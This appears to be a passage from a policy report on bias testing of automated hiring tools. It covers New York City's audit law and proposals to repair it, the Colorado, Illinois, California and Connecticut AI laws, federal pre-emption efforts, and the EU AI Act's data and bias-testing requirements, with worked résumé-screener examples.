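The law's supporters also hoped that publishing audit results would lead applicants to avoid employers with poor results, and employers to choose fairer tools to attract applicants. The effect on applicants is doubtful, because someone who needs a job may have little choice, and the summaries are hard to find and interpret. Nobody has to publish the biases of human recruiters, so an applicant who asks for a person instead of a program cannot know whether that will help. The effect on employers is harder to judge, because nobody knows which employers use these tools or how their selection rates have changed. Wright and colleagues therefore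 conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### Proposals to repair the law

The simplest fixes to the law would change how audits are published. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all on one public website. Employers would also have to preserve old audits, use a machine-readable format, and state the tool's version, the date it was first used and the period the data covers. These changes wouldn't require agreement on what fairness means, and they would have saved the researchers most of their searching.

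Other proposals would make the figures more informative. Auditors would account for people whose race or sex is unknown, measure disparities across the whole range of scores, including the cut-offs employers actually use, and explain how they pooled the data. They would also test for bias against more groups, such as older applicants and people with disabilities, though many employers would first need a way to collect data on those groups.

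The founders of Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, have also called for an end to the 2% exclusion. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors interviewed by other researchers had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law allowed employers to pick favourable results. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data and control the model. Gerchick and colleagues therefore suggest giving auditors more access, for instance through a connection that lets them run any test they choose without seeing the vendor's confidential code.

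They also propose that an employer register a valid audit with the agency before it uses a tool, and that the agency visibly punish employers that don't. A register would make missing renewals easy to spot. It would not end null compliance by itself, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would not register. To close that gap, the city could require employers to declare every tool they use for screening and explain why they consider any exempt, or it could extend the law to every tool that affects who advances, however little weight the tool carries.

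Adding a pass mark would be harder. If the city banned any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8, some harmless tools would fail because of chance results in small groups, and some harmful ones would pass because their data were pooled. Employers might also be tempted to raise the ratio by adjusting scores by race or sex, which federal law forbids. A more workable rule might treat a low ratio in a large enough group as a reason to investigate further. The employer would then have to test the tool for the particular job at the cut-off actually used, justify the practice and look for a less discriminatory alternative.

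## Which other American laws require testing for bias?

Few American laws outside New York City require private companies to test their software for bias. Most of the newer state laws instead require notice or make a company liable if its software discriminates. Liability gives companies a reason to test but doesn't require them to. The table groups the main laws by what they require.

| Demand | Law | Status in December 2026 |
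|---|---|---|
| Test for bias | New York City's Local Law 144 (hiring) | In force |
| Test for bias | Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms | In force |
| Disclose any test and its outcome | Colorado Privacy Act rules | In force |
| Notify people | Illinois's employment amendment | In force, but detailed rules postponed |
| Notify people | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
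| Notify people | California's privacy rules | Duties start January 1, 2027 |
| Notify people | Connecticut's SB 5 | Notice duties start October 1, 2027 |
| Avoid discriminatory results | Illinois's amendment and California's employment regulations | In force |

### Colorado's repealed AI Act

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to complete an annual impact assessment, a written review of a system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. The Act did not prescribe an impact ratio or any other statistic, and companies would not have had to publish the assessments. But an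 employer using the résumé screener would have had to consider each year whether the screener discriminated.

The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis warned when he signed it that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced it, later called it "really problematic", according to the complaint that Elon Musk's company xAI (2026) filed against the state in April 2026. By then, the legislature had delayed the Act's start to June 30, 2026.

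xAI argued that the Act violated free speech and equal protection, burdened interstate commerce and was too vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In xAI's view, the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's opinions. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order.

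In May the legislature replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Supporters wanted to reduce the burden on business. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the organisations likely to use these tools. Because the original Act never took effect, nobody knows how much its assessments would have cost or how many disparities they would have found.

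### What the new Colorado law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company that uses an automated tool in such a decision must:

- tell people beforehand that it uses the tool, for which a prominent public notice is enough
- within 30 days of a rejection or other adverse outcome, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information
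- on request, explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider the decision
- keep records that show compliance for at least three years

Developers must describe a tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data they trained it on. They do not have to say whether that data is representative.

None of this requires anyone to compare groups. Suppose the résumé screener rejects a woman because of a gap in her employment. She can learn that software scored her and what types of data it used. The gap is real, so she has nothing to correct, and the law does not require companies to correct scores. A human reviewer might reverse her rejection, but would see only her application and might never learn that the impact ratio for women is 0.67.

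Draft rules would also let rejected applicants see their own scores. These applicants could pool their scores, but they could not calculate selection rates because they would not have the scores of the people who passed.

The law does give companies other reasons to test. Complying with it is no defence to a discrimination claim. In such a case, the court divides fault between the developer and the company that used the tool, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The developer therefore has a financial reason to find a disparity before a claimant does.

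Another Colorado rule, *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03*, comes closer to requiring tests for bias. A company that profiles people for important decisions must disclose whether it has evaluated its profiling system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and what it found. A company that has done no such evaluation can comply by saying so. The rule may not help job applicants, because the state's privacy act mainly protects people acting in a personal or household capacity.

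### When a tool influences a decision

SB 26-189 covers a tool only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This test is broader than New York City's. If an employer gives equal weight to the screener's score, a work test and experience, the city's law does not cover the screener, but Colorado's law probably does.

In August 2026, the attorney general proposed two versions of a more detailed test. The office then chose the second, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, had judged easier for companies to use to avoid the law. Under the October draft, a tool was presumed to have influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision agreed with it. An employer could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed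 substantial information.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who reaches the same conclusion independently would still trigger it (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Agreement is indeed weak evidence of causation. If a recruiter and a screener each independently rejected 60% of applicants, they would agree on 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the employer knows how its recruiters work and the applicant does not, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence.

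### Why enforcement is on hold

SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general cannot enforce it yet. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, barred the state from enforcing the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same session until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The state may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling. xAI has 28 days to file its request after the attorney general adopts final rules, which the law requires by January 1.

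For example, if the attorney general adopted the rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to file. If the court then refused the injunction on March 1, the state could act only on violations after March 15. In most cases it would also have to give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

EPIC points out that SB 26-189 removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged in its lawsuit, which may make some or all of the claims moot. But the order applies to the new law, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that xAI has signalled that it will continue the lawsuit.

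Businesses want more certainty. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replies that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the release of the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules instead.

### Illinois, California and Connecticut

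Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The amendment does not require a bias audit or set a threshold such as four-fifths.

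Illinois employers must also notify employees when they use AI for covered purposes. The state's Department of Human Rights drafted detailed rules on these notices but had postponed them as of June 16, 2026. The notice requirement already applies, so employers have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate notice.

California's employment regulations do not require anti-bias testing, but since October 2025 they have stated that evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that found a ratio of 0.67 and did nothing would get little help from having tested. Employers must also keep data from automated systems for four years, which could give a later auditor the records needed to calculate selection rates. In July 2026,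 PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported that lawmakers were advancing bills with new testing requirements.

Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply to businesses with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, and to some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. They cover a tool only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. A recruiter's review counts as human involvement only if the recruiter understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would cover a screener that rejects applicants automatically, but not one whose scores a recruiter reviews in this way.

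A business covered by these rules must give notice before using the tool, and must offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer. It doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. This exception gives employers another reason to test, because an employer without any evidence that its tool meets those conditions would have difficulty defending its reliance on the exception.

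California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, but it doesn't require them to check whether the data is representative. In March 2026 a court refused to block the law while xAI challenges it, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Connecticut took parts of both approaches. Under its SB 5, signed in June 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated tool made the decision, but courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This change in discrimination law takes effect on October 1, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants and employees a tool's name and purpose, what data it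 analyses and where that data comes from. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement to explain the main reasons for an adverse decision (Cunningham and Witt), so rejected applicants may not learn what counted against them.

### Insurance, credit and health care

Insurance has the clearest testing duties. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through algorithms or outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records. It directs the state's insurance commissioner to make rules requiring insurers to assess whether their systems do so and report the results. A 2023 draft rule would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then investigate further if approval rates differed between groups by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. These estimates would have the same weaknesses as other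 inferred race data.

The 2021 law remains in force after this year's changes. SB 26-189 treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as already compliant in their insurance business, but not when they hire staff. New York State's insurance regulator also expects insurers to test. Under its 2024 guidance, they should check for disproportionate effects, look for a legitimate explanation and search for a less discriminatory alternative. These steps resemble those in a disparate-impact case, but the insurer has to carry them out before anyone sues.

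Federal credit law forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for refusing an application, but it does not generally require them to test for bias. Lenders have tested mainly because regulators could hold them liable for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, proposed in November 2025 to end that liability under its credit rules, which would weaken lenders' incentive to test. A narrower federal rule took effect in October 2025 for software that estimates home values for mortgages. It requires lenders to have quality controls that include random sample testing and are designed to comply with discrimination laws, but it does not specify a measure of bias.

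Since May 2025, a federal rule under the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It does not require them to compare error rates. The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so looking for tools that do would not have identified it, though the rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

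Colorado's new law adds little to the rules for health care because it exempts most health-care organisations from its main duties, except when they make employment decisions. These organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and more detail if a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance. The law also exempts medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees.

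### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace or block these state laws through federal pre-emption, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed a general override. In July 2025 the Senate left a proposed five-year ban on state AI laws out of a tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by the advocacy group Public Citizen that the ban would have blocked at least 200 laws.

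President Trump then called for a single federal standard and issued the executive order of December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the administration has instead directed agencies to challenge state rules and has pressured Republican allies in the states. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability.

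In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A ban limited to development might not affect most hiring laws, because they mainly regulate the employers that use AI. State leaders still feared losing the power to limit AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that any override of state AI laws will need support from both parties.

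The administration has continued to criticise laws against algorithmic discrimination. In July it published a proposal that singled out Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). For now, companies have to follow the state laws in force.

### What a national company must test

Suppose an employer uses the résumé screener at offices in New York City, Chicago, Denver, Los Angeles and Hartford. Of the hiring laws described here, only New York City's requires the employer to commission a bias audit. Illinois already requires it to give notice that it uses AI. From January 2027, Colorado will require it to give notice and explain rejections, and California's notice and appeal rules will apply if the screener rejects people without human involvement. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027.

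But the employer can be liable for discrimination in all five places, and it cannot learn from notices whether the screener discriminates. The New York audit is not enough either, because it leaves out age and disability, and Illinois and California forbid discrimination on those grounds too. The employer would need to test for these separately where it has the data. It could cite the results in its defence in California and Connecticut, but they might then no longer be confidential.

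## What does EU law require of training data and bias testing?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for bias and to use data that is "sufficiently representative", which none of the American laws described above requires. No one has to comply with Article 10 before December 2027. EU discrimination law already applies to these systems, but it covers their effects on people rather than the data used to develop them.

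### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device. Other systems are high-risk because of their use. The Act lists these uses in Annex III, and *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) groups them under biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Employment includes recruitment, so a résumé screener is high-risk.

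A provider may decide that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people do not qualify, so a provider could hardly claim the exemption for software that scores individual applicants.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. An employer that uses a screener is a "deployer", but it also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies the screener. Van Bekkum finds it unclear whether fine-tuning a model on new data counts as a substantial modification.

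### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for systems with a listed use, and on August 2, 2028, for systems built into products.

A system already on the market when Article 10 starts to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells its screener to a single employer in November 2027 can go on selling the same design to other private employers without meeting Article 10. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The scope of the exemption may depend heavily on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change, because retraining can alter how a screener treats a group even if the rest of the product stays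 the same.

### What evidence would satisfy Article 10?

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, doesn't name a statistic or set a threshold. The table suggests what the vendor of a résumé screener could offer for each of the article's main phrases.

| Phrase in Article 10 | Possible evidence |
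|---|---|
| "relevant" | Reasons for using each feature, and evidence that the label measures suitability |
| "sufficiently representative" | A defined target population, with each group's numbers compared against it |
| "to the best extent possible, free of errors" | Results of rechecking a sample of records and labels from each group |
| "complete" | Counts of missing values in each group, with the reasons |
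| "appropriate statistical properties" | Error rates for each group, with margins of error |
| "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" | Tests on data from the countries and jobs where employers will use the screener |
| "examination in view of possible biases" | Comparisons of labels, selection rates and error rates between groups |
| "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" bias | A record of the changes the vendor tried, with new test results for each |

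Whether training data is relevant depends partly on what its labels measure. Article 10 also requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data is "supposed to measure and represent". The vendor whose screener learned from past invitations would have to state that it treats an invitation as a sign of suitability. A regulator could then challenge that specific assumption, although stating it would not correct the label.

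"Representative" has several possible meanings, and Article 10 does not choose between them. "Sufficiently" makes the standard depend on what the system is for. A vendor could turn it into a number by deciding how precisely it needs to know each group's error rate. If the screener misjudges about 10% of people and the vendor wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the number of people it must test in each group is:

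1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 384.2

It therefore needs 385 people from every group, however small the group's share of applicants. A regulator might think 3 points too imprecise but could see the reason for the choice.

The vendor may meet these criteria with a combination of datasets. This is sensible when no single source covers everyone, but combining data can hide a shortage of records for some groups. Suppose 1,000 records of warehouse workers are 20% women and 1,000 records of office workers are 80% women. Half of the combined records are of women, but only 200 are of women who worked in a warehouse.

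The words "to the best extent possible" mean that a few wrong labels or missing values would not put a provider in breach, but the provider would need to show that it looked for them and fixed what it could. An overall rate of errors or missing values would be weak evidence, because a dataset missing 5% of its performance reviews might be missing a quarter of them for one small group.

The requirement about the setting is hard to meet when one product serves many customers. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Greek company that rents an employment system to a Dutch employer. The company cannot effectively remove discriminatory effects without knowing how the employer uses the system and on whom, but Article 10 does not explicitly require the employer to help.

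Providers must look for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This happens, for example, when a screener is retrained on the people it selected. The Act does not define bias or say how much correction is enough. Van Bekkum reads the duty as covering only the datasets, which would exclude bias from the algorithm's design or from how employers use it.

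If a provider does not train a model, Article 10 applies only to its testing data. A vendor that only instructs a general-purpose language model to judge résumés might argue that this rule covers it. If that argument failed, the vendor would depend on the model's developer for information about the training data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and access the developer will supply.

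### Article 4a and sensitive data

A vendor or employer usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a screener disadvantages an ethnic group. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, in principle prohibits using such "special category data", which also includes data on religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and trade-union membership. Explicit consent can lift the ban, but it is often invalid when one side has power over the other, as an employer has over an applicant. Sex and age are not special categories, so a vendor can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

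The 2026 regulation added another exception, Article 4a. It lets an organisation use special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation must:

- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- prevent re-use by technical means, and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes
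- control and document access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data
- keep the data from all other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough

Invented applicants are a form of synthetic data, so a vendor would have to consider a paired test on names first. The vendor could reasonably argue that such a test does not show how the screener affects real applicants.

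Read literally, the ban on sharing complicates independent audits because it stops an employer from giving data on applicants' ethnicity to the vendor or an outside auditor. The employer could still calculate the selection rates itself and pass on totals that identify nobody.

"Strictly necessary" is also a demanding standard, judging by how the EU's highest court has used the phrase in other data protection cases. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider must define precisely which biases it is looking for, choose the least intrusive method and use only a sample of the records if that is enough.

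The old Article 10(5) set the same conditions, but the European Union deleted it days before it was due to apply. The main change is that the exception, once limited to providers of high-risk systems, now also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models under Article 4a. The new exception became available in the summer of 2026, so providers can use it while they prepare for 2027.

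In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. According to van Bekkum, the company had no exception that let it use the sensitive data it needed. Article 10(5) would not have provided one, because dating apps are not high-risk, but Article 4a covers them.

Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias under Article 10, and Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for anyone else. This matters because the GDPR also requires a general legal basis for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum considers a legal duty the most plausible basis for providers. An employer with no duty to test would need another basis, such as its "legitimate interests", and applicants could then object to the use of their data. If many did, the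 remaining data might no longer be representative.

The case for the exception is that developers need ethnicity data to find which other features, such as postcode, stand in for ethnicity. The EU's reason for extending it is that bias can also come from deployers, or from systems that are not high-risk, such as some tools that assess applications for public permits.

The privacy objection is that more organisations will now hold sensitive data, and each one could lose or misuse it. Van Bekkum describes two limits in the old exception that reduced this risk. Only providers could hold the data, and they could not use it to monitor a system continuously after launch. Article 4a removes the first limit. It may also loosen the second, because an employer's use of the exception is not limited to the datasets used in development. The objection is strongest for small employers. A company with 12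 applicants from an ethnic minority would take on the risk of storing their data but could not calculate a reliable selection rate, so it would struggle to show that it needed the data.

### Who checks, and against which standards

For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. Among these uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Systems built into products follow the assessment procedure for the product. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later, and bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain a provider's documentation through them.

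A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. What Article 10 means in practice will therefore depend largely on these standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing them.

The two most relevant standards are still drafts. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias from an algorithm's design as well as from data. That makes it broader than van Bekkum's reading of Article 10. The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. In July 2026 both drafts were with the European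 Commission, and Danish Standards expected public consultations in September (*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). The consultation on bias opened in October, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026).

By then, only one AI Act standard had reached the Official Journal, and it concerned quality management. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) also lists a published European document on data quality, and a European version of an international document on unwanted bias came out in 2024. But *Standardised bias?* points out that these are a technical report and a technical specification, not standards.

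The Commission blames the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The wording of the law is also a difficulty. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who leads the group drafting the dataset standard, asks how anyone can standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

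According to Napolitano, the draft on bias requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, rather than assume it is unless a test proves otherwise. This could make a large difference when there is little data. In an earlier example, 300 of 600 men and 19 of 50 women passed, a pass-rate ratio of 0.76 that was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 1.09. A provider that had set its tolerance at 0.8 could not rely on the lack of significance, because the true ratio might be far below 0.8.

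Under the draft, the provider chooses which measure to use, because no system can satisfy them all. A vendor that chose equal true positive rates could meet that target with a screener that has a low impact ratio.

Napolitano reports that the draft also requires providers to test their data and the system's outputs, but only recommends checking the effects on people in practice. A provider could therefore follow the draft without finding out which applicants employers invited to interviews.

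Outsiders have a limited view of how the standards are made. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that it could not share the committee's minutes with the general public, citing data protection and copyright. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to make the process more open.

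### Complying with Article 10 and still discriminating

Under EU law, an employer discriminates indirectly when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer need not have intended to discriminate, and EU law sets no threshold like the four-fifths rule. In employment, the protected characteristics are sex, age, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation.

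Equality bodies already apply discrimination law to algorithms. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, and the French equality regulator agreed in October. Meta rejected the French ruling, arguing that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested.

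The screener that learned from recruiters who disliked employment gaps could likewise break discrimination law even if its vendor had met Article 10. Its training data was representative and recorded the recruiters' invitations correctly. The screener gives suitable applicants 0.8 if they have no gap and 0.2 if they do, and gives unsuitable applicants 0. The vendor might find this bias and respond by recommending a cut-off of 0.1, which every suitable applicant passes. If an employer with little time for interviews uses 0.5 instead, it rejects every suitable applicant with a gap.

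| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (tested by the vendor) | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (used by the employer) | 225 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.67 |

The vendor has examined its data, acted on the bias it found and checked that its remedy works, so it has a good claim to have met Article 10. But women now pass only two-thirds as often as men. The employer's aim of reducing the number of interviews is legitimate, but the higher cut-off is not necessary to achieve it, because the employer could have chosen among the suitable applicants at random. A court would probably find indirect discrimination, and the vendor's documentation would not be a defence.

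A vendor's choice of measure could also hide the problem. If the vendor tested the screener at 0.5 but counted only the applicants whom the recruiters had invited, the ratio would be 0.88, within a tolerance of 0.8. A regulator could object under Article 10 that the vendor had ignored bias in the invitations. But the vendor assesses its own system, so a regulator might never review the test.

Rejected applicants would struggle to discover any of this. Employers in New York City must publish their audit results, but only the provider and the authorities would see a bias profile. Napolitano notes that people have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness a provider chose or what biases it found. An applicant who suspected discrimination could complain to a national equality body, which could ask the market surveillance authority for the vendor's file. However, the vendor might never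 have had to compile that file if it had sold the same design before December 2027.
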